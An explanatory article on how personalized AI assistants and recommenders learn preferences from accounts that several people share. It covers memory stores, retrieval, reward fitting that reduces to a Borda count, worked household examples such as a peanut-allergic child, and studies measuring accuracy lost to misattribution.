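# Whose preferences does a personalized AI assistant learn? Shared accounts, changing moods and mistaken identity

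## What does a personalized assistant learn from, and how often is that more than one person?

A personalized AI assistant is a chatbot, voice assistant or software agent that adapts its behaviour to the person using it. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Amazon's Alexa+ all do this to some degree. They work out what someone wants from a record of what that person has typed, chosen, rated, corrected or asked them to remember. Researchers call this preference learning, and film recommenders and search engines have done it for decades. The record almost always belongs to an account or a device, which several people can share.

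Suppose a parent pays for a chatbot subscription and shares the login with a partner and a nine-year-old. On Monday the parent asks for low-salt dinners and short replies. On Wednesday the partner, planning a night out, asks for the best steakhouse in town. The child spends the weekend on fractions and asks for a joke in every explanation. By Sunday the assistant might have noted that the user wants low-salt meals, likes steakhouses, is learning fractions, prefers short replies and enjoys jokes. Each note accurately records something one of them typed, but together they combine three people's preferences into a profile that fits none of them. When the parent next asks for help with a letter to the landlord, the partner's and child's preferences can affect the draft.

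An account is a login, a device is a piece of hardware such as a phone, laptop or kitchen speaker, and the person is whoever is typing or talking. A service can observe the account directly, and usually the device, but it has to infer the person. Accounts, devices and people don't necessarily match one to one. A woman may have a work account and a private one, and her son may be the one using a tablet signed in to her account most evenings. A shared account is one login or device identifier that more than one person uses. Attribution means deciding which of them a choice, a statement or a stored fact belongs to, and an attribution error assigns it to the wrong person.

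### How an assistant becomes personal

The language model underneath a chatbot keeps nothing from one conversation to the next, because its parameters, the billions of numbers set during training, stay the same for every user. The text that the model receives before it answers, called the prompt or the context, varies between users, so the easiest way to personalize an assistant is to put information about the user in the prompt.

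With saved memory, the model picks out details during a chat that may be useful later and writes them down as short notes. The service keeps these notes under the user's account in a memory store, a collection of facts and summaries. When the user opens a new chat, software copies notes from the store, or a summary of them, into the prompt the model answers. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* describes two versions, an older list of separate items and an "improved" memory that continually updates a broader summary. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude saves individual topics during the conversation, and the feature is on by default for free users and individual subscribers.

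Willison (2025), in *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier*, showed what one of these summaries looked like. Willison, a programmer and blogger, first noticed the feature after asking ChatGPT to put a dog in a pelican costume and getting a picture with a Half Moon Bay sign that nobody had requested. Willison then got ChatGPT to print the hidden text. It included a line of metadata with the name on the account and a long list of statements about "User", in the singular, such as that the user is an avid birdwatcher, is based in Half Moon Bay, California, and enjoys cooking. OpenAI has since changed the system, so the exact layout is out of date, but in this format every statement is attributed to one person. If a spouse had asked all the questions about pelicans, the summary would presumably still have called the user an avid birdwatcher.

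A summary included in every chat has to be short. Retrieval avoids that limit by searching past chats on demand. After the user sends a message, the model writes a search query, and a search system returns the best-matching passages from past chats. The software adds those passages to the prompt, and the model writes its answer. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. Claude does this for paying users and shows the search as a step in the chat. ChatGPT looks for relevant context only when it is likely to improve a reply, and OpenAI says that details such as a location or diet may be included in a web search. Google extended Gemini's use of past chats to free users outside Europe in February 2026, as 9to5Google (2026) reported.

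Google's Personal Intelligence feature, announced as a US beta in *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, also searches much more than chats. It connects Gemini to a user's Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search data. Google's paper *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026) explains that one user's emails and photos often exceed the model's window of a million tokens (words or pieces of words) by orders of magnitude. The software therefore has to select and condense the relevant pieces, which Google calls context packing.

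Relevance here depends mostly on topic, so a search for restaurants the user has liked can turn up the partner's steakhouse as readily as the parent's low-salt dinners, because both are in the same account and fit the query. Drawing on more sources also brings in more of other people's behaviour, since a YouTube history may come largely from the living-room television. Google's published set-up instructions for the feature require users to mark which face is their own when they connect Google Photos, but to connect YouTube or Search, users need only have the history switched on. Venkatachary lists shared household accounts, with YouTube as the example, among the reasons the system may mistake someone else's preferences for the user's.

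The third route changes the model itself, or a scoring function that steers it. The service shows the user two answers and records which one they prefer, or it collects a thumbs up or a thumbs down. From these judgments it fits a reward function, *r*, which gives every possible answer a number, higher for answers the user would like better. In the usual formulation, the probability that the user prefers answer A to answer B is

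1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Equal scores give even odds, and a large gap gives near certainty. The service can then use *r* to choose among several drafts, or train the model further so that its answers score well. The assumption of one person per account is easiest to see here, because the score depends only on the question and the answer, not on who judged it. If the child approves of a joke and the parent disapproves of a similar one, the fitting procedure treats their judgments as those of one inconsistent user.

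The documentation for the large chatbots describes this route only as a way to improve a model that everyone uses. OpenAI may train on chats and remembered information from personal accounts when the "Improve the model for everyone" setting is on. Google trains on prompts and responses after taking steps to filter or obscure personal data, and asks users to give a thumbs down to over-personalized answers. Neither company describes a separate model or reward function for each account. Recommender systems, by contrast, routinely keep a set of numbers for each account and adjust it with every click or rating.

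Recommenders and assistants store preferences differently, so two decades of recommender research may only partly apply to assistants. When two people share a recommender profile, their tastes blend into one set of numbers, and no single number belongs to either person. An assistant's memory store can keep a parent's note and a child's note separate and readable, but without recording whose they are. Retrieval also keeps the original words, which sometimes reveal who wrote them. An assistant's errors should therefore be easier to find and undo, at least for a user who opens the settings and looks. They can also do more damage, because assistants have begun to act for users. When a personal agent sends email or makes purchases through a user's connected accounts, a preference filed under the wrong person can lead it to send a message or place an order based on that mistake.

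### What the notes contain

Researchers outside the companies cannot access other people's stored memories, but European data protection law entitles users to a copy of their own data. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Das and colleagues (2026) relied on that right to analyze ChatGPT histories donated by 80 regular users, most of them in Europe or the United States. ChatGPT had stored memories for 65 of them, 2,050 in all.

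Participants had asked for only 84 of these memories, about 4%, and ChatGPT wrote the rest on its own. The researchers identified requests by looking for words such as "remember", "store" and "note that", so they would have missed requests worded differently, though probably too few to change the result much. Neither the owner of an account nor anyone who borrows the account chooses most of what ChatGPT stores.

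About 28% of the memories held personal data in the legal sense. About 52% recorded something psychological, such as an emotion, an intention or a belief. Desires were by far the most common kind, appearing in 73% of the psychological entries. Much of a memory store is therefore a record of what somebody wants, so it matters whose wants they are.

Dash and colleagues also compared the notes with what users had typed. On average, 84% of the words in a note appeared somewhere in the user's history, including earlier memories. A language model graded how well each note followed from that history. It rated 77% of the notes as direct statements or paraphrases and 14% as logical inferences, which leaves 9% with weak support or none. One participant asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT recorded that the user likes Nirvana. The grader marked that note as weakly supported, because asking for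 similar bands does not establish that the user likes Nirvana. In a shared household, the request may also have been made for somebody else.

The result is reassuring about whether notes match the text, but it doesn't show whether they describe the right person. Every check compares a note with the text in the account, so a note about the child's fractions would pass them all. There is also a hint in the study that errors may spread. Word overlap was 47% when the researchers compared a note with only the message that triggered it, and 84% when they added the rest of the history and the earlier memories. They read this as a sign that old memories may influence new ones. If so, a preference recorded under the wrong name in March could affect what the assistant writes down in June.

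A larger audit by Garimella also suggests that ChatGPT saves most memories without being asked. *What does ChatGPT remember about you?* examined 12,112 memories from 766 users and found that 99.4% showed no sign of a request. It also found that 703 memories, or 5.8%, contained identifying information about people other than the user, such as children's names and ages or a spouse's employer. These belonged to 205 users, more than one in four. So even when only one person uses an account, its memories can describe several people, and the assistant has to keep "the user's daughter is eight" apart from "the user is eight". Garimella used a language model to label the entries and presents the work as a first pass, so the percentages are approximate. Both audits cover ChatGPT's short, separate notes, and the newer running summary may behave differently.

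### Who shares, and why

There is no good estimate of how many AI accounts serve more than one person. *Don't Look, But I Know You Do* (Song, Lee and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, with a survey of 245 people in South Korea and interviews with 36. But it recruited participants through personal contacts, social media and university forums, and removed nine respondents who did not share an account, so everyone left in the survey did. The survey describes account sharing in some detail but can't be used to estimate how common it is.

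Three quarters of the respondents mainly used ChatGPT, and 11% used Claude. About 45% shared an account with family, 26% with friends, 23% with coworkers and 8% with strangers. Interviewees knew of two to ten users on their account, but three could not give a number, and one of those three owned the account. A remedy that relies on the owner to tell the assistant who else uses the account may therefore not always work.

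Saving money is an obvious reason to share an account, and Song and colleagues classify sharing arrangements partly by whether the users split the bill. Earlier research on other kinds of account found that people also share for convenience, out of trust between partners, and to work together. Some owners do not use the account themselves, so the name on the login is not the name of anyone in the conversation. OpenAI's terms prohibit account sharing, which gives people a reason not to report it, so surveys are likely to underestimate how common it is. Song and colleagues also found that people change what they do on a shared account because others can read the history. That history may therefore mix several people's activity and omit whatever each of them wants to hide from the others.

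People also share accounts outside Korea. In *Culturally Situated AI Safety for Youth*, Alzahrani and Sharma (2026) interviewed 31 parents, teachers and young people in Saudi Arabia and analyzed about 2,000 social media posts. They found people sharing ChatGPT accounts to save money, within families and even with strangers. The study is qualitative, so it does not measure how common the practice is.

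Age limits also encourage account sharing. In March 2025, according to Axios' *Study zeroes in on AI's youngest users* (2025), users had to be at least 13 for ChatGPT and 18 for Claude. Google has since opened Gemini to younger children under parental controls, but a ten-year-old still can't have their own ChatGPT account. Common Sense Media (2026) found that 86% of American children aged 9 to 17 had used AI in some form. Some of that use presumably goes through a parent's login, but how much is unknown.

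Commercial surveys do little to fill the gap. Self Financial's *The Cost of Unused Paid Subscriptions 2026* (2026) reports that 76.2% of American subscribers share logins with people outside their household, up from 46.5% a year earlier. Streaming companies were cracking down on sharing at the time, so the 30-point rise seems more likely to reflect a change in the sample or the questions than a change in behaviour. The figure also covers paid subscriptions of every kind, so even if it were sound, it would not show how often a personalized assistant learns from more than one person.

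Older evidence is better for streaming and household devices, where sharing is often legitimate. Song, You and Lee (2021), in *I Might be Using His...But It is Also Mine!*, surveyed 160 users of Korean and international streaming platforms and interviewed 31. About nine in ten survey respondents shared an account. Just over half of the sharers did so to split the cost, often with people they had found online, and about two fifths shared casually with family, friends or colleagues.

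The interviews suggest that viewers share profiles even though these platforms let them have separate ones. People lent out their own profiles without telling anyone. One man who shared his with his mother reasoned that the others on the account would think he was the one watching. Another put the account on the family television, where his mother, sister and father all used it, and only later made his parents a profile. In the most crowded case, five profile holders had let in eleven more people between them. One account owner assumed that nobody shared their profile.

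Studies of shared computers found the same reluctance to switch. Egelman and colleagues, as summarized in the streaming study by Song and colleagues, found that families complained about the time and mental effort of changing profiles, and proposed a common "family account" as a compromise. Matthews and colleagues distinguished six kinds of household sharing, including borrowing, helping and accidental sharing. A parent who types one question for a child, for example, would not describe the account as shared, but the question still enters the record. Sharing can also happen without consent. In a survey of 294 people by Shay and colleagues, 30% reported that someone had got into their email or social networking account without permission. In one set of web-search logs, 56.5% of the machine identifiers covered several searchers.

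The motives for sharing an account and the habit of briefly lending a login clearly carry over to chatbots, but these rates may not. People may be slower to share a chatbot account than a streaming password, because a year of private questions reveals more than a film history. But a chatbot account usually has no profiles, so everyone who uses it adds to a single record.

Smart speakers are the one kind of assistant whose makers plan for more than one user. Adults in a home can share a single Alexa account and Alexa+ membership, with a profile for each, according to Amazon's *About Sharing Your Alexa Experience in the Alexa App*. But Amazon's *About Remember This with Alexa+* states that the notes people ask Alexa to remember are available to anyone using a supported device logged into the account. For music, Amazon recommends setting up voice recognition so that Alexa+ chooses songs to suit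 the person speaking, rather than based on what the household "has been playing collectively".

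## What does a learner end up with when several people's choices are merged?

Software that fits a single scoring function to several people's merged choices has to resolve their disagreements, even though its input doesn't indicate that there are several people. Researchers understand quite precisely how the standard method does this. It in effect counts votes, so whoever uses the account most casts the most votes.

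### Learning from choices

The formula given earlier for the chance that a user prefers one answer to another is the Bradley–Terry model. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published it in 1952, though Ernst Zermelo had used the same idea to score tournaments in 1929. Its scores represent how much a person values each option and are called utilities or, often in AI research, rewards. The probability depends only on the gap between two utilities. A person picks the better option 73% of the time when the gap is 1 and 95% of the time when it is 3, so people in this model make more mistakes when two options are close.

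The software learns by searching for the utilities that would have made the recorded choices most probable, a procedure called maximum likelihood. If one person made all the choices and their mistakes follow the formula, then with enough data the fitted utilities match that person's own, apart from a constant added to all of them.

That guarantee no longer holds when the choices depend on something missing from the model's data. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls such factors hidden context. On a shared account, the obvious hidden context is who is answering. A person's mood and the day of the week can also be hidden context.

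They proved that with hidden context, the standard method ranks options by their Borda count, a measure used in voting. An option's Borda count is the average share of choices it wins against each option on the list, counting one half for the comparison with itself. The count ranges from near 0 for an option people almost always reject to near 1 for one they almost always prefer.

The fitted utilities rank the options by total wins, regardless of who preferred each option or how strongly. If the model predicts fewer wins for a curry than it actually had, the software raises the curry's utility to improve the fit. It stops adjusting the utilities only when every option's predicted wins equal its actual wins. An option with more actual wins therefore ends up with more predicted wins, which in this model requires a higher utility.

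The proof assumes that people compare every pair equally often, that data are unlimited, and that the model can give each option any score. Real systems meet none of these conditions exactly, so the Borda count only approximates what they learn. A model whose scores all depend on the same limited set of parameters can even rank one answer above a second when everyone prefers the second, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) describe in their survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*.

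### The peanut dish

Suppose a parent and a child who has a peanut allergy share an account that suggests dinners. The parent gives 70% of the feedback and the child 30%. Given two dishes, each always picks the one they value more.

| Dish | Value to parent | Value to child | Borda count | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peanut | 1 | −10 | 0.63 | −2.3 |
| Spicy | 0.8 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
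| Mild | 0.6 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.72 |

The parent prefers the peanut dish to both others, and the child prefers both others to the peanut dish, so the peanut dish wins 70% of its comparisons with each of them. Its Borda count is (0.5 + 0.7 + 0.7) / 3 = 0.63. The spicy dish wins 30% of its comparisons with the peanut dish and 70% with the mild one, so its count is (0.3 + 0.5 + 0.7) / 3 = 0.50. The mild dish wins only the child's 30% against each of the others, so its count is (0.3 + 0.3 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.37. The peanut dish has the highest count, so the learner ranks it first.

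Average utility weights each person's utility from a dish by their share of the feedback. The peanut dish gets 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−10) = −2.3, the spicy dish gets 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.56, and the mild dish gets 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.72. This puts the mild dish first and the peanut dish last, the reverse of the learner's ranking.

The two measures disagree because a choice shows which dish someone prefers but not by how much. The Borda count records the child's −10 only as a last place, so −1,000 or −0.1 would have produced the same count. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the Borda count averages an option's percentile in each person's ranking, while average utility averages the values themselves. Extreme likes and dislikes therefore count for less in the Borda count. Their example is a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and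 find information about Pell Grants, which help low-income students, a slight nuisance. The chatbot learns to leave it out, which greatly harms the minority who need it. They also point out that catering instead to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

A better algorithm would not solve this problem, because the choices don't contain the missing information. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this with two options and two equally common kinds of people. Option A is worth 0 to everyone. Option B could be worth 3 to half the people and −1 to the rest, for an average of 1, or 1 to half and −3 to the rest, for an average of −1. Either way, each option gets half the choices, so no amount of data can show whether B is better than A on average. Ranking options by how often people choose them does give the same order as ranking them by average value when people's departures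 from the average follow the same pattern for every option. Ordinary differences in taste might come close to meeting this condition, but an allergy doesn't, because it concerns one dish and matters enormously.

The example depends on how consistently the parent chooses. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, assume instead that each person follows the Bradley–Terry formula individually, and so sometimes picks the option they value less. A parent who values the peanut dish only 0.2 more than the spicy one would then pick it just 55% of the time, and a rate so close to half shows that the preference is weak. With the values in the table, the Borda counts become 0.54 for mild, 0.53 for spicy and 0.43 for peanut, the same order as the averages. If both people choose five times as decisively, the peanut dish ranks first again. Gölz and colleagues prove that the worst-case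 loss grows with decisiveness. When each person supplies one comparison and people choose very decisively, every learning method can achieve only a small fraction of the best possible average utility, and the standard method's worst case is at least about twice as bad as the best method's.

The theorem covers models that developers fit to choices, such as recommenders of this type and the reward functions that companies use to train a chatbot for everyone. It does not cover stored written notes. A note that "the user is allergic to peanuts" contains exactly the information that the choices leave out, although an assistant that applies it to the whole account will keep peanuts from the parent too. Experiments are needed to find out how a language model weighs conflicting notes, and it may not follow any voting rule.

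### Three flatmates and a flat profile

Merging people's choices can also leave no consistent ranking, even when each person has one. Suppose three flatmates use a kitchen speaker equally often. Ana likes jazz best, then pop, then the news. Ben's order is pop, news, jazz, and Cleo's is news, jazz, pop. Two of the three prefer jazz to pop (Ana and Cleo), two prefer pop to news (Ana and Ben), and two prefer news to jazz (Ben and Cleo). Voting theorists call this a Condorcet cycle.

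Each kind of audio wins two thirds of its comparisons with one rival and one third with the other, so all three have a Borda count of 0.5 and the learner gives them equal utilities. It would do the same for a household that doesn't care what it hears. If Ana uses the speaker slightly more than the others, jazz gets the highest utility. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) argues that choosing the option with the highest Borda count can't represent a group like this, because any single fixed choice hides the lack of agreement.

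### What "incoherent" can mean

Merged profiles can be incoherent in three different ways, and a household's profile can have one of these faults without the others.

Sometimes no single utility function fits the choices. In the peanut household, people choose peanut over spicy 70% of the time and spicy over mild 70% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, they should then choose peanut over mild 84% of the time, but they do so only 70% of the time. The best fit gives peanut, spicy and mild utilities of 0.58, 0 and −0.58, and gets all three percentages wrong. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves that, in general, the combined choices of people who each follow the formula do not follow it. The misfit may be harmless, since a model can get the percentages wrong and still rank the options sensibly.

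A fitted function can also match nobody's preferences. Gölz and colleagues say it describes a "mythical" user, whose tastes best explain everyone's choices. Shirali and colleagues give an example with three kinds of reader. One strongly wants long summaries, one strongly wants short ones, and one slightly prefers medium length. The learner picks medium, which nobody wants very much, although long or short summaries would give higher average utility. In the peanut household, by contrast, the learned ranking is exactly the parent's and leaves out the child's preferences.

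The target may also change with how much each person uses the device. In the peanut household, the order depends only on whether the parent gives more than half the feedback. If the child uses the account more over the school holidays and gives 51% of the feedback, the mild dish moves from last place to first, though nobody's tastes have changed. Average utility also shifts with usage, but the parent would have to give more than 98% of the feedback before the peanut dish came first.

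The learned order can also depend on which options people compare. Shirali and colleagues examined 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys and found that changing the mix of alternatives could alter the Borda ranking in 306 of them (20%), including the top choice in 136. A recommender's earlier predictions affect this mix because they determine which options its users see.

### Reasons to misreport

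Under a Borda count, people can sometimes get a better result by misrepresenting what they like. Suppose the parent now gives 60% of the feedback. If both answer honestly, the peanut dish still wins, with a count of 0.57 against 0.50 for spicy and 0.43 for mild. But if the child always chooses spicy over mild, despite liking mild better, the spicy dish rises to 0.63 and wins. The child avoids the dangerous peanut dish by giving up on the mild one, which had no chance of winning. The feedback then falsely suggests that everyone in the house prefers spicy food to mild.

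Siththaranjan and colleagues took this incentive from voting theory and did not test whether people act on it. The child would have to know the parent's tastes and roughly how the system counts votes, which seems difficult for a nine-year-old. A simpler tactic is to give more feedback, since nothing limits each person to one vote. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists choosing which comparisons to supply as one way that people who understand the rule could shape the outcome. Households may also distort the record for other reasons. For example, Song and colleagues found that people behave differently on a shared account because others can read the history.

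### Detecting that something is missing

Siththaranjan and colleagues also proposed a way to notice hidden context. Standard preference learning gives each option one number, whereas their method, distributional preference learning, gives it a range of possible values. In one version, each option gets a bell curve with its own mean, μ, and width, σ. The probability that people prefer A to B is then

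Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Another version spreads the probability over ten fixed values. A wide spread suggests that an option's value depends on something the model can't see. More data won't necessarily shrink the spread, because it stands for variation between contexts and not for a lack of evidence.

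To summarize a whole dataset, they calculate *r*², the share of the variation in utility that comes from differences between the options. A value of 1 would mean no hidden context, and lower values mean more of it.

Their 2023 experiments used a public set of chatbot comparisons from Anthropic. Raters had chosen the more helpful answer in one part of the data and the less harmful answer in the other. The questions in the two parts were so different that they could reveal which criterion applied, so the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion. They then trained versions of Llama 2 with seven billion parameters, a small model by today's standards. The bell-curve version had an *r*² of 0.89 on the helpfulness data and 0.77 on the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 on the two combined. The corresponding figures for the ten-value version were 0.63, 0.53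 and 0.41. The lower *r*² on the combined data therefore revealed the mixture in both versions, though neither had been given any information about it.

The researchers also tried judging each answer by the bottom 1% of its range instead of the middle, so that an answer that scored very badly on either criterion would lose. They tested this on 187 pairs of answers to jailbreaks, prompts that try to trick a chatbot into harmful replies. Standard learning on the combined data ranked the harmful answer higher in 25% of pairs, compared with 13% for the cautious ten-value version. Accuracy at picking the more helpful answer to ordinary questions fell only from 68% to 66%.

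That caution would help at the family dinner table, but it has limits. The ranges still come from either/or choices, so they can't distinguish a child who values the peanut dish at −10 from one who values it at −0.1. The experiment also mixed two labelling criteria in equal parts, which is simpler than the mix of preferences in a family. A low *r*² doesn't show what is missing, since it could come from two people, one person's moods, or somebody tapping at random.

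### Newer work without names on the data

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 study how much a learner can find out when it doesn't know who made each choice. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) takes the simplest case, a question on which the answers split evenly. Half the people may always prefer A and the other half B, everyone may waver between the two, or nobody may have a preference and the interface made them pick one. The paper proves that anonymous either/or answers can't distinguish these three cases, even though personalizing would help only in the first.

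Two changes to the data would distinguish forced choices from lasting disagreement. The first is to let people answer "no preference", which shows when they would otherwise have been forced to choose. The second is to ask each person the same question twice. If the disagreement is lasting, people contradict each other more often than they contradict themselves. In the peanut household, two answers picked at random disagree 42% of the time, while two answers from the same person never do. Saravanan and colleagues checked their results only on synthetic data.

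Without such links, a learner can't even tell how many people there are. A different household might have three people. One gives 40% of the feedback and ranks the dishes peanut, spicy, mild. Another gives 30% and ranks them spicy, peanut, mild, and the third gives 30% and ranks them mild, peanut, spicy. Their combined choices split 70 to 30 on every comparison, exactly as the parent's and allergic child's did, but nobody in this household ranks the peanut dish last.

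Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, accept that the true mix of people can't be recovered. They instead train a small set of scoring functions and give each a weight. If 70% of people prefer one answer to another, functions with about 70% of the total weight should score it higher. This keeps the minority's preferences represented, and the system can offer answers from several of the functions or let the user pick one. However, a function need not correspond to any particular member of the family.

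Shirali and colleagues prove that average utility can't be learned from anonymous choices, but that pairs of answers from the same person are enough to estimate how much people differ and to partly correct the standard method. They also simulated three types of user who liked replies of different lengths. Standard learning from anonymous choices agreed with the true average in 89.6% of cases, and agreement rose to 93.9% with answers from every type on every question. Learning from merged choices can therefore be right most of the time and still go wrong on the questions that divide people.

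*How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) calculates how many times each person must repeat a comparison before a learner can rank options by average utility. One comparison per person isn't enough, however many people take part. The number needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest difference in average utility that the ranking has to detect, so halving Δ adds roughly a constant number of repeats. Even so, it is hard to get enough repeats on a public site like LM Arena, where volunteers vote on chatbot answers. An early dataset from the site held 240,000 votes by 90,000 users, fewer than three each on average. A household provides plenty of repetition, because a few people make thousands of choices, but nobody has recorded which choices came from the same person.

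### Might the household want a compromise?

Groups such as families often want an option that everyone can live with. Halpern and colleagues note in their survey that the Borda count has a reputation for finding one, since it favours options with broad support over those that some people love and others hate. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with five people and three colours. Three people prefer blue, then red, then green, and two prefer red, then green, then blue. Red beats blue by 7 to 6 in the Borda count, although a majority likes blue best. The paper treats this result as counterintuitive, but red is quite a sensible choice for a shared living room because nobody ranks it last, while two people rank blue last.

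The same thing can happen with dinner. Suppose one adult ranks four dishes steak, pasta, curry, salad, and the other ranks them salad, pasta, curry, steak. Pasta beats two of the other three dishes in both rankings, so it wins two thirds of its comparisons however often each adult uses the account. It comes first as long as neither adult gives more than two thirds of the feedback. If they eat together, the merged profile works well for them.

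However, the compromise is fragile. If the steak lover gives 70% of the feedback, steak wins. When two people rank the options in opposite orders, as the parent and child do, the Borda count never puts the middle option alone at the top, and the favourite of whoever uses the account more comes first. The spicy dish scores 0.50 however the feedback is split. An option with broad support can also be bland, like the medium-length summaries. A household that wanted a compromise would presumably choose its own rule for finding one, and it's hard to see why that rule should weight people by how often they use a device. The household would probably also exclude the peanut dish before voting.

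Much of what people ask an assistant for is meant for one person. A compromise between a parent's letter to the landlord and a child's fractions helps neither of them. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, quantify this with an example of two equally common types of user and two possible answers, where each type values only its own answer. Any policy that treats everyone alike achieves an average utility of 1/2, even if it picks answers at random, while a policy that gives each type its own answer achieves 1.

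They also developed a method that learns to serve different groups differently and tested it on people's ratings of four coffees. With a method that ignored groups, the best single policy for the worst-served group would have served it 1.28 times as well as the policy it got. With their method, the ratio fell to 1.08. The ratio approaches 1 when nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite and the system can serve it, which supports the case for a shared profile in a household that mostly agrees. But the method requires information about which groups a user belongs to. Brodkey and colleagues suggest that account-based assistants can get this from custom instructions, settings and saved memory, but on a shared account those may also mix several people's preferences.

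## How much does sharing an account damage recommendations?

When people share a profile, the measured loss in recommendation accuracy ranges from almost nothing to about 40%. The loss depends on how the software makes recommendations and how similar the people are. Nearly all the evidence comes from shopping, video and web search, where researchers can compare suggestions with what people then chose.

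Most of the studies concern collaborative filtering, which recommends items by comparing the histories of many accounts. A user-based system finds accounts with similar histories and suggests what those accounts chose. An item-based system measures how often two items occur in the same accounts, then suggests items that often occur with those already in an account's history. Both systems treat each account as one person, a problem researchers are still trying to fix. *DisenReason* (2026), for instance, proposes a way to infer how many people use each account.

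### Bland lists, lopsided lists and unlabelled lists

In *Top-N recommendation for shared accounts*, Verstrepen and Goethals (2015) asked what an item-based system should recommend when it has no clues, such as the time of day, about who is using the account. Their data recorded only what people had chosen, with no ratings or dislikes. They addressed three problems, which they called generality, dominance and presentation.

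Suppose a family's bookshop account holds a parent's three crime novels and a child's three dinosaur books. Two books of the same kind have a similarity of 0.5, but a crime novel and a dinosaur book have a similarity of 0. A bestselling cookbook, which all sorts of people buy, has a similarity of 0.3 to every book in the account. The system scores each book it might recommend by adding up its similarities to the six books in the account. A new crime novel scores 3 × 0.5 = 1.5, as does a new dinosaur book, and the cookbook scores highest at 6 × 0.3 = 1.8.

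The cookbook therefore comes first, although on separate accounts it would score only 0.9 and lose to the crime novel or the dinosaur book. This is the generality problem, in which items that suit everybody slightly outrank items that suit one person well. Zhang and colleagues had warned informally in *Guess Who Rated This Movie* (2012) that suggestions for an account shared by two dissimilar people might match neither.

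If the parent buys seven more crime novels, a new crime novel scores 5.0, the cookbook 3.9 and a new dinosaur book 1.5. A shop with enough crime novels can then fill the whole list with them, leaving no recommendations for the child, a problem Verstrepen and Goethals called dominance.

One person's tastes can dominate the recommendations even when both people use the account equally. A parent and child sharing an account can look just like a single user with an unusual combination of interests. Guo, Krauth and colleagues (2021) studied such users in *The Stereotyping Problem in Collaboratively Filtered Recommender Systems*. If people who like one kind of item tend to dislike another, collaborative filtering treats liking the first as evidence of disliking the second. It may then recommend items for only one of the two interests, whatever the user's own ratings show.

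Even a list balanced between two people's tastes can seem poor if it doesn't show whom each suggestion is for. If two adults each get five good film suggestions in an unlabelled list of ten, each may conclude that half the list is rubbish. One person interviewed for *How does the User's Knowledge of the Recommender Influence their Behavior?* (2021) shared a Netflix account with family and found its recommendations irrelevant. "It's kind of their preferences mixed in the recommendations," they said.

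Verstrepen and Goethals' solution scores each candidate against whichever part of the history supports it best. The score has to allow for the size of that part, for example by dividing the total similarity by the square root of the number of books. The new crime novel and the dinosaur book, each supported by three books, both score 1.5 / √3 = 0.87. The cookbook, supported by six, scores 1.8 / √6 = 0.73 and drops to third.

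That correction does not prevent dominance, because with ten crime novels in the account, a new one still scores 5 / √10 = 1.58. The method also chooses suggestions whose supporting parts together cover the account's history, which makes room for a dinosaur book. Finally, it shows the supporting books beside each suggestion, so a child who sees three familiar dinosaur books can tell who the suggestion is for.

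Verstrepen and Goethals tested their method on artificial shared accounts, which they made by merging the histories of randomly chosen users. The method outperformed ordinary item-based filtering on several datasets. Nurjanah, Putra and Rismala (2018), in *Top-N Recommendation for Shared Account on Book Recommender System*, repeated the test on two book datasets. Fewer readers had zero recall, meaning their list contained none of the books held back for the test, and it was easier to tell whom a suggestion was for. Counting the people with zero recall is sensible because an account can have a good average even when one member, such as a child, gets no useful suggestions.

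### What perfect attribution would gain

Random strangers probably have less in common than a family does. White and Awadallah's *Personalizing Search on Shared Devices* (2015) used data from people who actually shared computers. The analytics company comScore had installed monitoring software on the computers of American volunteers, who indicated which of them was searching. The researchers used six months of clicks from early 2013, made by 68,908 searchers on 28,003 machines, to predict what people would click on in July.

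White and Awadallah proposed "attribution-based personalization", in which a search engine would divide a machine's history among the people who use it, work out who is typing a new query, and apply that person's profile. To measure the most this could gain, they used the volunteers' own record of who had searched instead of inferring it.

Each profile recorded the share of someone's clicks that went to pages on each topic, such as Sports/Tennis. The topic with the largest share was the predicted topic of the next click. In the paper's invented but typical example, three people share a machine whose largest topic is tennis. Tennis is the favourite of only one of them, and another makes 75% of their clicks on football pages and none on tennis.

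White and Awadallah compared profiles built from a machine's whole history with profiles built from only the searcher's own. They ran the comparison once with all past clicks and once with only clicks from past queries that shared a significant word with the new query. Precision is the share of queries for which the profile's top predicted topic was right. Recall is the share for which the right topic was among the profile's top predictions, up to ten, and F1 combines the two.

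| History used | Measure | Whole machine | Searcher only | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All clicks | Precision | 0.179 | 0.206 | +15.1% |
| All clicks | Recall | 0.820 | 0.781 | −4.8% |
| All clicks | F1 | 0.294 | 0.326 | +10.9% |
| Related queries | Precision | 0.625 | 0.892 | +42.7% |
| Related queries | Recall | 0.736 | 0.732 | −0.5% |
| Related queries | F1 | 0.676 | 0.804 | +19.0% |

Knowing who was searching made the top prediction right for about three more queries in every hundred when predictions used all clicks, and for about 27 more when they used related queries. The gain with related queries may be larger because two people can type the same word and want different things, even though matching by topic should remove most of what other people had looked for.

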